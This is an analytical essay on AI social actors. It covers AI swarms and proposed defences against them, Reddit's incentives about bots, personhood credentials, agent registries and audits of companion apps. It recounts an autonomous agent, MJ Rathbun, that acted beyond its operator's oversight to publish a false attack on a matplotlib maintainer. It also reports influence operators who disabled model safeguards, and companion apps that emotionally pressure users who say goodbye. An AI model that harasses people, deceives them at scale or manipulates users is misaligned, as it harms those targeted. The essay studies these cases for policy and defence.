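The Act doesn't ban bots or require platforms to label every automated account. A platform that hosts thousands of undisclosed AI personas breaks the law only if its efforts against them were inadequate, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for adequacy. The Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms, which could help them estimate the number of fake accounts, but it doesn't authorise them to run secret experiments on users.

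In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, partly because X sold blue check marks without meaningfully checking who the buyers were. Users rely on the check mark to judge whether an account is genuine, and it had once meant that Twitter had confirmed the account holder's identity. The Commission explained that the Act doesn't require platforms to verify users, but forbids them to claim falsely that they have. If Reddit ever gives verified humans a badge, it will need to be careful not to claim more than a passkey proves.

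### Who profits from fake activity

A platform that sells advertising has a financial reason not to search thoroughly for bots. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that $847 million of Reddit's $895 million in revenue last quarter came from advertising. A fake account that starts a lively argument keeps real people on the page, where they see more ads. The Zurich accounts, which earned a lot of karma, benefited Reddit in this way.

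Advertisers may also pay for clicks that no person made. The investment research firm LevelFields sued Reddit over this, and a judge dismissed the case in December 2024. According to PPC Land, the contract required Reddit to use "reasonable means" to show ads to the right audience, but not to prevent charges for fraudulent clicks.

On the other hand, Reddit's product is conversation between people. Google reportedly pays it $60 million a year to use that conversation, and both Google and advertisers would pay less if they believed machines were writing it. Novaknown estimates that about 40 cents' worth of bought votes can raise a planted product recommendation high enough that chatbots are likely to quote it, so fake posts can also make the content Reddit sells to AI companies less reliable.

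These incentives give Reddit good reason to remove bots that people notice, but much less reason to search for convincing ones, because each discovery lowers its user figures and reveals a problem that customers didn't know about. MediaPost's *AI Threatens Ad Quality, Rewrites The Internet* notes that Huffman's post gave no estimate of how many ads had been shown to bots. Reddit has outside firms measure how well it filters fake advertising traffic, but it doesn't appear to have announced a similar check on how many of its comments come from people.

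## The proposal for defending platforms against AI swarms

The Zurich team ran 34 accounts, and a researcher read every comment before it was posted. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) considers what could happen if one operator ran thousands of accounts with hardly any supervision. The paper, by 22 authors who are mostly computer scientists and psychologists, also proposes a set of defences.

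### What makes a group of accounts a swarm

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts, by contrast, mostly repeated the same messages on a fixed schedule. The Zurich accounts wouldn't count as a swarm because a person approved every comment.

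The proposal's main concern is "synthetic consensus", a false impression that many independent people agree. If twenty neighbours separately complain about a new clinic, their agreement is evidence that something is wrong with it, but twenty complaints written by one operator are no stronger evidence than a single complaint. People also tend to adjust their views to what those around them seem to think. A swarm could therefore mislead people without posting a false claim that a fact-checker could correct.

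Schroeder and colleagues separate what has been documented from what they expect. The documented evidence they cite includes laboratory studies in which language models shifted people's beliefs, and deepfakes that appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data.

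Most of the paper's other claims are projections. It predicts that swarms could run millions of small experiments to find the most effective messages, drive journalists and politicians out of public life with tailored abuse, and slowly change how a community talks. In the most extreme scenario, swarms spread so much doubt about courts and electoral commissions that voters accept a postponed election. The paper describes these outcomes as conditional, since much depends on how platforms rank posts and earn money.

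Some of the same researchers reported in October that they had found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence campaigns at scale (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*). They expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying strategy and local knowledge and AI supplying volume, translation and personas.

### What AI-run campaigns have achieved

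The campaigns closest to a swarm came to light in 2026. According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a New York Times story that relies largely on unnamed officials and researchers, state-backed groups in Iran and China and two Israeli companies used AI agents to open fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and post from them with little human involvement. The operators used open Chinese models, which they could run on their own hardware, and in most cases had turned off the safeguards. The story calls the campaigns crude, and it is unclear how far the accounts remembered conversations or learned from people's reactions.

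Meta's account of what seems to be the same Iranian campaign is more modest. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta removed 35 accounts, some of which posed as American students and activists, and that the operators used AI to make some of their content. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the network's meme pages, which is a lot for a state-backed campaign. But Meta called the engagement "meaningful but limited", and every journalist and politician the operators asked to collaborate declined or ignored them.

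OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two less successful campaigns, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts about data centres and tariffs. Most of the posts got little or no response. Both campaigns rated one on the Breakout Scale, which AI companies use to rate such campaigns from one to six. A rating of one means the content stayed in a single community on a single platform.

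Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine operations that used its model Claude. In one, a French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and more than 300 X accounts, and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The report rates this operation two because hardly anyone outside the network responded. It rates an operation in the Central African Republic four, but that operation had a radio station that broadcast its material every day.

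Occasionally a post does reach a larger audience. In a 2025 campaign aimed at Iranians, most posts drew little attention, but a video that used AI-generated images and urged people to storm Evin Prison got more than 46,000 views, according to CyberScoop.

AI has made propaganda easier to produce. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a Russian-linked site that began using AI to write its articles. The site then published more, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found that AI had made campaigns faster and larger, whereas researchers had expected it to make them more sophisticated.

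There are good reasons to doubt that this changes many minds. Most of these campaigns lacked an audience, and cheaper text doesn't supply one. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Kalla's eight-week experiment suggested that even people who talk to a covert persuader may not change their views much. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) also treats the effect on public opinion as an open question.

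But follower and view counts don't measure beliefs, and the companies can only report campaigns they caught. Anthropic stopped several before they could build a following. More importantly, the failed campaigns mostly broadcast from new accounts and websites, while a swarm would join existing communities. The Zurich accounts did that and easily got attention. Nobody has yet measured what happens when dozens of such accounts appear to agree, which is the situation the Science paper is about.

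Influence campaigns can also reach people through chatbots. Shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about a Texas Senate candidate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The video was less than two weeks old, so the tools had probably found the claims online rather than learned them in training. The defences that platforms apply to accounts would not have prevented this.

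### Detecting coordination

The first defence Schroeder and colleagues propose is software that continuously scans a platform for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent. Because it would assess behaviour, no one would have to decide whether posts are true. Meta already enforces its ban on coordinated inauthentic behaviour this way, according to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). The proposal would add a legal duty to run such detectors and let outsiders audit them. Regulators could enforce that duty by having app stores or advertising markets drop platforms that refuse.

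The French agency's network left traces that a detector can find. On 11 September 2025, its websites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. A swarm would avoid this pattern by varying its wording and timing. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites a study in which bot detectors trained on older data were less accurate on a simulated network run by language models. Other traces are harder to remove, such as the shared hosting that investigators also used to link the agency's sites, which better writing wouldn't have hidden.

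The opposite error is to mistake a real movement for a fake one. Union members who share a template letter and fans who post at the same moment are coordinated too. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) makes the general point that coordination doesn't always come from manipulation. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could exploit the resemblance by training a swarm to copy the patterns of genuine protest.

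Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, and its detector catches 95 per cent of AI accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human accounts. The share of flagged accounts that are human depends on how many accounts AI runs.

| | 2% of accounts run by AI | 0.1% of accounts run by AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI accounts | 200,000 | 10,000 |
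| Human accounts | 9,800,000 | 9,990,000 |
| AI accounts flagged (95%) | 190,000 | 9,500 |
| Humans flagged (1%) | 98,000 | 99,900 |
| All flags | 288,000 | 109,400 |
| Share of flags that are right | 66% | 8.7% |

If 2 per cent of accounts are run by AI, about one flag in three falls on a person. If only 0.1 per cent are, more than nine in ten flags do, even though the detector is equally accurate. This is because the 1 per cent of people it wrongly flags then outnumber all the AI accounts.

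A platform that banned every flagged account would therefore remove roughly 100,000 people in either case, and in the second case more than ten people for each AI account. For 99 per cent of flags to be correct in the second case, the detector could wrongly flag only about one human in 100,000. A platform also can't tell in advance which column applies to it, because nobody knows the true share of AI accounts.

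So a flag should lead to a further check, not straight to a ban. If staff spent ten minutes on each of the 109,400 flags, the work would take ten people about a year. A second automated test with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags from 8.7 to about 90 per cent, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. They often wouldn't be, since both tests may wrongly flag someone who posts at odd hours in imperfect English.

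Detectors that examine groups of accounts could be more accurate than this calculation suggests. Forty accounts that have slightly odd habits and share a server are much stronger evidence of a swarm than one odd account. But if a detector wrongly flags a group, the platform can silence a whole movement at once.

The arithmetic is also a problem for the paper's proposal that companies promptly disclose when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour. If companies did this publicly before checking the flags, they could label almost 100,000 people as suspected bots. It would be safer to tell only the account holder until someone has reviewed the case.

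Auditors would need to know a detector's error rates, which are hard to measure without accounts already known to be AI or human. They could investigate a random sample of flagged accounts by hand to estimate how many were flagged correctly. To estimate how many AI accounts the detector missed, they would also need to investigate a sample of unflagged accounts, which would have to be large if AI accounts are rare.

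### Shields, simulations and defensive agents

Schroeder and colleagues also want platforms to offer optional "AI shields". A shield would label posts that probably come from a swarm, explain why, and let the user hide them or move them down the feed. The scoring could run on the user's device to protect privacy. Mistakenly labeling a post would do less harm than mistakenly banning an account, because the post would stay up for everyone else.

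In the experiments by Gallegos and colleagues, though, labeling messages as AI-written didn't make them less persuasive. A label saying that forty accounts may belong to one operator might work better, because it gives readers a reason not to count the accounts as forty opinions, but it would need testing. Hiding the posts should work for the people who choose it, but they may not be the people a swarm is most likely to sway.

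The paper suggests pooling anonymous feedback from shields into an early warning system. A swarm could corrupt the feedback by approving its own posts and reporting its opponents', so the system would first have to keep swarms out.

Simulation would let defenders practise by filling an artificial social network with AI agents, releasing a simulated swarm and seeing whether detectors found it. Researchers would know exactly which accounts belonged to the swarm, which they almost never know on a real platform. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates AI-enabled influence campaigns on a large scale.

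The weakness is that the simulated public usually consists of language models too, so a detector could learn to tell one kind of model from another and then fail on people. The paper suggests that simulation may be the only reliable way to see how swarms behave, which seems too strong. Anthropic was able to watch operators plan their campaigns on its service, and platforms can study networks they have removed. These cases are the best available check on whether a simulation resembles real campaigns.

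If manipulation gets through, the authors would consider using defensive AI agents that post openly labelled replies. They consider this perhaps their riskiest proposal, because a government could use such agents to drown out its critics. They would allow it only with independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as manipulation, and verified evidence of a campaign. They also want the agents to post few replies, because a flood of them would crowd people out as the swarm did.

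Labelled agents can persuade people. The chatbot that argued against COVID-19 conspiracy theories lowered belief in them even among people who knew it was an AI. But the participants had agreed to a long conversation, and people who find a government bot replying under their posts may react differently.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Platforms could also ask for evidence of who is behind an account instead of inferring it from behaviour. Schroeder and colleagues call stronger provenance one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, but warn that proof of being human is "no panacea". Reddit's passkey check, for example, is limited because one person can pass it for many accounts.

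*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter system that would still let people post anonymously. Suppose Ana wants to join a forum that allows one account per person. She goes to an issuer, which could be a government office or another trusted body. The issuer checks that she is a real person who hasn't already received a credential, for example by seeing her in person or examining a document. It then gives her a credential, which she stores on her phone.

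When Ana signs up, the forum requires proof that she holds a valid credential. Her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof confirms that some approved issuer has vouched for her, but doesn't disclose her name or which credential she holds.

The phone also produces a pseudonym for that forum, for example by combining a secret number on the phone with the forum's name in a calculation that nobody can practically reverse. Ana gets the same pseudonym whenever she returns, so the forum can refuse her a second account or keep her out after a ban. She gets a different pseudonym on a different site, and nobody can link the two, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

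Requiring a credential for each account would have been a serious obstacle for an operation that Anthropic traced to a Turkish company, which ran about a thousand fake accounts on X to influence Malaysian politics. The operation would have needed about a thousand people's credentials. The requirement would have done little to stop any one person from letting an AI write under their name, because a credential limits the number of accounts and doesn't show who wrote a post.

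Credentials can also help correct detectors' mistakes. A platform could ask only flagged accounts for proof, which would let most of the 98,000 wrongly flagged people in the example clear themselves in seconds. If 5 per cent of them had no credential, 4,900 people would still be unable to do so.

Some groups are probably more likely than others to lack a credential. Millions of internet users have no official identification, and refugees may be unable to get any. Biometric systems can help, and *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes one that identifies people by their irises, but many people won't want to have their eyes scanned. Having several issuers gives people a choice but weakens the limit on accounts per person, because someone with a credential from each of five issuers could open five accounts unless the issuers find a private way to check for duplicates.

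People could also sell or lose their credentials. If people rented theirs out for $10 a month, an operator could have a thousand verified accounts for $10,000 a month, which a government could easily afford. Thieves could take over phones, and an employer or violent partner could force someone to verify an account. Strong privacy makes this harder to police, since nobody can trace a rented credential across sites or back to its owner. Making people verify themselves again from time to time would raise the price of renting and limit how long a stolen credential works, but it would burden everyone else.

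The hardest problem may be the issuers' power. A government that issued credentials could refuse them to dissidents, who then couldn't post on any site that required one. It could also issue credentials to people who don't exist. The cryptography proves only that an issuer vouched for someone and can't show whether the issuer was honest. Some of the states that run influence campaigns would be the natural issuers for their own citizens. A platform could reject a dishonest state's credentials, but that would shut out the state's real citizens too.

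Adler and colleagues recognise these dangers in general terms and call for fair access, checks on issuers and protection against attack. Their strongest argument is that if fake accounts become unmanageable, platforms may demand government ID, which would be worse for anonymity than a well-designed credential. That supports trials on a few services now, but not requiring a credential to speak online, especially while most known campaigns fail to find an audience. Honest AI agents raise a separate issue, since they need a way to identify themselves as AI.

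### Sharing evidence and cutting off the money

Each company investigates only the part of a campaign it can see. Anthropic can see the planning but not the published posts, and Meta may not know which model wrote the posts on its platforms. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies that would combine this evidence and publish verified reports. Regulators could base cases on its findings, but the observatory itself would not punish anyone.

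The observatory would need data that companies may not want to share, and money from governments that may themselves run covert campaigns. Political support can also disappear. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the US government was cutting back its work on exposing influence campaigns just as AI was making them more efficient. A network spread across many countries should survive such cuts better than a single agency. Even a modest observatory would be useful if it got companies to measure reach the same way and to report the campaigns that succeeded as well as those that failed.

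The last group of proposals aims to make fake activity less profitable. Private firms sell fake followers, likes and whole influence campaigns, often very cheaply. Under the proposals, platforms would pay nothing for content that swarms spread, discount fake engagement when they rank posts and share revenue, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. Audited figures would help because platforms profit from fake activity and have little reason to look for it.

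Discounting also suits an imperfect detector better than banning does. A person whose likes the platform wrongly ignores loses very little, but ignoring the likes of a thousand fake accounts removes most of their value to whoever bought them.

States that run their own campaigns don't depend on advertising revenue, so these measures would affect them less. But several of the 2026 operations came from commercial firms. Anthropic found that the French agency's sites took different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying. Shrinking the market for such firms' services would make deniable campaigns harder to buy.

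Politicians would have to pass the laws, but some of them are customers. Schroeder and colleagues want the rules to cover parties, candidates and officeholders, but admit that many of them won't want to restrict tools that help their own campaigns. The company behind the Malaysian accounts sought a contract with the country's communications regulator, although Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

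## AI agents that act for someone: who answers for them

An AI agent can keep working for days while the person who started it does something else. If it harms a stranger, the stranger may be unable to find out who started it. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, ran into this problem in February 2026. Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and people download it about 130 million times a month.

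### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, writes that AI tools had brought a surge of poor contributions to projects like his, so Matplotlib accepted new code only if a human who understood it was involved. An account called crabby-rathbun then proposed a small speed improvement on GitHub, where the project's volunteers store and discuss their code. Willison (2026) notes that the proposal answered a task labelled "Good first issue". Matplotlib keeps such tasks for beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing this one up than the change itself would have taken him. He closed the proposal because the account's website said that it was an AI agent named MJ Rathbun.

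The agent replied with a link to a 1,100-word post on its blog. The post called Shambaugh a prejudiced gatekeeper who felt threatened by AI, and mixed details from his public record with invented ones. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its post rather than his account.

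The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. It withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Readers could hold the reporter and the site responsible for the article, but nobody knew who ran the agent.

### What is known about the agent's autonomy

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack, in a statement that Shambaugh quotes. They described the agent as a "social experiment". The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model use programs and online accounts unattended. The operator had told it to fix bugs in scientific software, blog about its work and answer comments. When it told them about a comment, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it beforehand, and that afterwards they only told the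 agent to act more professionally.

The operator also released the agent's "soul" file, the plain-English instructions that define its personality. The file contained a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and the instruction "Don't stand down". OpenClaw's default settings let an agent rewrite this file, and the operator didn't know when that instruction had appeared.

Public records confirm only part of this. GitHub's data show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and Shambaugh found that the attack came eight hours in. No one person could have typed all that. But the attack took only an hour or two, and the data can't show whether the operator sent an instruction during that time. Willison points out that prompting an agent into this kind of attack is trivial. The evidence about private instructions comes from the operator,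 who has reason to play down their part, and from the agent's own comments, including a statement that it had deployed itself.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These figures are one person's judgement, though he has studied the evidence closely. He thinks the answer matters little, because either way harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace. It matters more for assigning blame, because an operator who ordered the attack acted deliberately, while one who failed to supervise the agent may only have been careless.

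### People posing as agents on Moltbook

The 5 per cent possibility is plausible. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened shortly before the attack. Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University, which estimated that 54 per cent of the network's activity came from humans posing as bots. He adds that it is unclear whether these people typed the posts themselves or told their agents what to write.

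Reddit can check that a person is present by asking for a fingerprint, but no test can show that a Moltbook post was made without human involvement. Solving a puzzle too quickly for any human shows only that software is running, and the agent's owner may still have dictated the post. Timing helps slightly, because software that runs on a timer posts more regularly than a person typing. But people can schedule posts too, and an owner who sends one instruction a day barely changes the pattern. A startling post on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence of what agents do when people leave them alone.

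### Who knew, who had control and who could pay

The operator had the most control over MJ Rathbun. They could have required the agent to ask before publishing anything, or stopped it when complaints arrived. An operator can also take away an autonomous agent's passwords or switch it off, so a comment from the agent's account was wrong to argue that an operator can do little beyond adding a line to its instructions.

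In a California court, the operator couldn't argue that the agent caused the harm autonomously. A state law in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars that defence for defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system (Srinivasan, 2026). A claimant must still prove that the defendant did something wrong and that it caused a loss. In *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), Shambaugh says he doesn't consider the post libellous, because its false statements weren't damaging enough. The operator might therefore owe him nothing, even if he identified them by getting an email address from GitHub by subpoena and then a name from Google.

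The companies that supplied the language models knew much less. The Decoder reports that the operator switched between several providers, so none of them could see everything the agent was doing. Each could have closed the operator's account or trained its model to refuse to write such a post, as Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude do when asked on their websites. Anyone suing a provider would first have to find out which model wrote the attack. Product liability law also mainly covers injuries and property damage, not harm to reputation.

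OpenClaw's makers probably didn't know this agent existed. They did choose the default that lets agents rewrite their own personalities, and they could have required agents to get approval before publishing. But their software was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and because the code is open, anyone can remove a safeguard. People who give software away may also have little money to pay a claim.

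GitHub hosted the account and the blog. It had a record of what the account did there, and it could have removed the post or suspended the account once someone complained. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account because he wanted a public record. American law generally protects hosts from having to pay damages for what their users publish.

Srinivasan notes that the law usually assumes a developer builds a system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it. The EU's AI Act has gaps where an agent does things its designers did not anticipate. A hobbyist like this operator may not be a deployer under the Act, since that term covers only professional use.

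Courts have had less trouble assigning responsibility when the organisation behind a system is obvious. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. The law firm Jones Walker concludes from this ruling and from work by a Singaporean regulator that a system's autonomy is unlikely to be a complete defence. But the passenger knew whom to sue, because the chatbot was on Air Canada's website.

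Some politicians want to make the agent itself answerable. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report that Argentina's Congress is considering a form of company that people would own but only agents would run, and that Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July. Someone could sue such a company in its own name, but the owner could leave it with no money and let it take the blame. Hadfield and colleagues recognise that people might use legal personhood to avoid liability.

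### How owners explain what their agents do

The operator wrote that they didn't know why MJ Rathbun "decided" to publish a takedown. People who build AI companions talk about them in a similar way, according to *A Life of Its Own*, a November 2026 study by Feng, Xiao and Shen. The study examined the code of twelve open-source projects and interviewed ten women who had built or modified companions that could, for example, wake on a timer, use tools or send messages unprompted. Nine of the women saw their companions as romantic partners.

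One woman's agent used a scheduled wake-up to look at the website of a school she regretted not attending. She knew she had programmed the wake-up, but said of the agent that "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment". Feng and colleagues argue that this way of thinking diffuses responsibility. The developer sets the defaults, the user configures the system and the model fills in the rest, but the result looks like the agent's own choice.

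The study didn't measure blame or cover who should pay if a companion harmed an outsider. In one interview, though, another woman felt hurt when her agent forgot things, but attributed this to engineering and said "He himself isn't like that". If many owners think this way, they will credit agents for kind acts but blame nobody for bad ones, though one interview is very little evidence.

Participants tended to set firm limits after something had gone wrong. One gave her agent read-only access to files after it had altered some on her computer. The woman with the school had connected an email account so that her agent could write to pen pals without her reading the letters, which is close to telling it "you respond, dont ask me".

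Feng and colleagues want owners to be able to inspect anything an agent does that affects other people, even if the owners don't read its diary. They also recommend enforcing limits in code, because a written instruction, such as the rule "Don't be an asshole" in MJ Rathbun's soul file, works only if the model follows it.

### Identifiers that lead back to a person

Shambaugh wants policies that make AI agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, hold operators liable, and require platforms to enforce these rules. The European Commission already expects agents to say whom they act for, but anyone can write a false name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argued early on for building systems around agents as well as training them to behave.

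Agents are harder to identify than people because software can copy itself, split and merge. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) separate "thin" identity, which ties an action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which distinguishes one agent from another over time. Thick identity would be difficult to establish for MJ Rathbun, an agent that used several models and could rewrite its own personality, but Shambaugh only needed to know which human was responsible for its actions.

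Hadfield and colleagues describe a design for tracing an agent to the person responsible for it, which came from a workshop they held in August 2026. The operator would register the agent with an independent registry, which would record who was responsible and issue a pseudonymous identifier. The identifier would normally differ from site to site, as with personhood credentials. Like a number plate, it would not show most people who was responsible, but the registry could be used to find out.

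The registry could also hold a profile of the agent, listing the models it uses, the tests run on them, what the agent may do and who authorised it. A site could ignore all this, check only that an identifier exists, or ask for particular details. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data and release it only through a legal process after the agent had caused harm.

If MJ Rathbun had been registered, one request to the registry could have replaced the subpoenas to GitHub and Google. But if the post wasn't libellous, a court might have refused to order the registry to reveal the operator's name. A registry that only forwarded complaints, without revealing the name, might have helped Shambaugh more, because he could have asked the operator on the first day to stop the agent instead of appealing to them on his blog.

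### Records and authenticated delegation

A full record of the agent's actions, including its instructions and every change to its soul file, could settle whether the operator ordered the attack. The operator would normally keep this record, so it would need protection against later editing. One method is to give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry alters every later code, so anyone who kept a copy of the latest code can detect the change. This method wouldn't reveal an instruction the operator never recorded. The model providers may have their own logs of what the operator and agent sent them, but a claimant would have to get these from each company and combine them.

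In authenticated delegation, the operator gives the agent a digitally signed permit that a website can check before letting the agent act. A permit might allow MJ Rathbun to propose code and answer comments for 30 days, and the operator could revoke it at any time. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, adds that permissions should not expand unnoticed when one part of a system hands work to another.

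A permit might not have prevented the attack, because this operator wanted the agent to blog and would have allowed it. A permit that covers publishing is easy to write, but one that also excludes unfair attacks on people is much harder. Requiring approval for each post would have given the operator a chance to stop the attack. Someone who tells an agent not to ask might approve every post without reading it, but could no longer say that they had played no part.

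### A duty to admit only identified agents

These tools do little if registration is voluntary, because an operator who wants to stay anonymous won't register. A law could require platforms such as GitHub to turn away agents without an identifier. MJ Rathbun would then have had to register or leave, because it openly said it was an AI. Shambaugh told Weiss he had been lucky that the agent disclosed this. Another operator could tell an agent to pose as a person, and a platform that wanted to prevent this might have to ask everyone for a credential proving they are human.

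Platforms could also reward registration. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes a draft US bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would require certain platforms to let registered agents act for users "on the same terms as a user". The bill would also impose duties on agents over data use, privacy and cybersecurity, but these would do little for a stranger whom an agent insults.

All of this is harder if the operator runs an open model on their own computer. No model provider has logs or can close an account, and the only full record is on a machine that the operator can wipe. Hadfield and colleagues mention agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and that investigators eventually traced to OpenAI. Investigators might find no such company behind an agent on a home computer.

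GitHub, however, can still check an identifier or a permit wherever the model runs, because the agent has to use GitHub's service to propose code there. A duty on platforms is therefore more robust than a duty on model developers. But it covers only what happens on the platform, and the operator could have hosted the blog on their own server.

### The case against identifiers

A registry of agents would also record who uses them and for what. Someone might have an agent ask clinics about an abortion or contact a journalist. Pseudonyms would hide that person's identity from the clinic and the journalist, but not necessarily from the registry, a hacker who breaks into it, or a government that can demand its records. Having a neutral party hold the data helps only while that party stays neutral. Hadfield and colleagues accept that identifiers could expose sensitive information and inconvenience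 people who have to prove they aren't agents.

Registration would also burden hobbyists more than companies. Six of the ten women whom Feng and colleagues interviewed had no programming experience when they began. They would have to register their companions, keep the profiles up to date and perhaps register again after changing a model. A large company can automate this paperwork, but an amateur might give up or ignore the rules. The registration system would also have to handle agents that copy themselves or exist for only 20 milliseconds.

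The people whom identifier rules are meant to catch are the most likely to ignore them. A harasser could pass an agent off as human, use a stolen identity or pay someone else to register it. Identifiers would work better for careless operators who have nothing to hide. If Shambaugh's favoured explanation is right, MJ Rathbun's operator was careless. But the operator stayed anonymous even when they came forward, so they might not have registered the agent.

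Hadfield and colleagues would limit the burden by asking for more information as the stakes rise, for example when an agent tries to open a bank account, rent AI chips or synthesise biological material. This is sensible, but proposing code and writing a blog post would presumably count as low-risk, so the scheme might not have required MJ Rathbun to identify itself. Matplotlib could still demand an identifier from any agent that tries to contribute. That would let the project protect its volunteers without requiring registration from everyone who posts through a program.

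## Audits of companion apps: what a test can show

An identifier can lead a victim to the person behind an AI agent, but someone has to test the agent to find out how it behaves. Companion apps are the easiest AI social actors for outsiders to audit, because anyone can download one and talk to it without asking the company.

### Inspecting the apps

For *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (2026), Brigham, Qin and Kohno searched Apple's and Google's app stores in October 2025 and found 489 apps that advertised AI companionship. They chose 30 to inspect closely: the ten with the most reviews, ten at random from the rest of the top tenth, and ten at random from all the others. In December one researcher signed up for each app, looked through its screens, sent nine scripted messages and tried to delete the account.

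Only 14 of the 30 apps displayed a notice that the content came from an AI. In nine of them, the notice was at the top of the chat and scrolled out of view, and it stayed visible throughout in only two. Twenty-four apps had an adult rating, but five of those never asked for the user's age. When the researcher typed "im depressed", no app responded with a helpline or a warning.

The notice appeared in 14 of the 30 apps (47 per cent), but the share across the whole market is probably lower. It appeared in seven of the ten biggest apps, four of the middle ten, and three of the ten that represent about 440 smaller ones. Weighting each group by its size gives about 32 per cent of all apps, a rough figure because it depends mostly on the last ten. It is also a share of apps, not of users, who are concentrated in the big ones.

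*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular apps in more depth: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025, a researcher recorded the screen while following a script through sign-up, free use, a paid subscription and its cancellation. Colleagues then marked every "dark pattern" they saw, meaning a design that benefits the company at the user's expense.

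They found 276, of which 87 hid or distorted information, 100 skewed the user's choices, and 89 did neither. Paradot told the user it was creating memories, then showed an ad for an upgrade when the user tried to look at them. Linky put its daily rewards on the subscription page. When the researcher said they planned to cancel and delete the app, Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!"

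The annotators disagreed about 23 of the 276, mostly over when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation. They had discussed their notes before the final count, so this figure doesn't measure how often two people working independently would mark the same things. The totals are also a poor way to rank apps, because an app with more features has more screens on which to find something, and an oversized "subscribe" button counts as much as a plea to stay.

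Rauh and colleagues also compared the apps' legal documents with EU law. Linky's and Nomi's privacy policies allowed the companies to use data for "any purpose", although the GDPR requires companies to specify their purposes. Every app except Replika could change its terms immediately and without notice. All five apps' terms implied that users were responsible for what the service produced and for their own safety. AI Accountability Lab's *Policy Brief on AI Companions*, by the same team, adds that several apps applied foreign law to European users and didn't name the legally required local representative. These are researchers' readings of the law, not rulings, but a regulator could easily check them because the documents are public.

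A document shows only what a company has promised or reserved the right to do. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Governance of Intimacy*, found that Nomi's terms let the company use what people write as part of a sale of the service. To find out what apps do, Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What's On Your Mind?*, took apart 25 Android apps for mental health and companionship. They looked for trackers, which are pieces of code that send information about users to another company, and 24 of the apps contained at least one that the privacy policy didn't name. The companion app Talkie contained 21 trackers, and its policy named none of them. This is firmer evidence than a count of dark patterns, because checking whether a policy names a tracker doesn't require judging what counts as manipulation.

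### How apps respond to a goodbye

Nora, the persona in the Juniper example, pleads with users who try to log off. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how often real apps do this. In each conversation, the language model GPT-4o played the user for four messages. The researchers then sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and classified the reply.

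| App | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes | Share |
|---|---|---|
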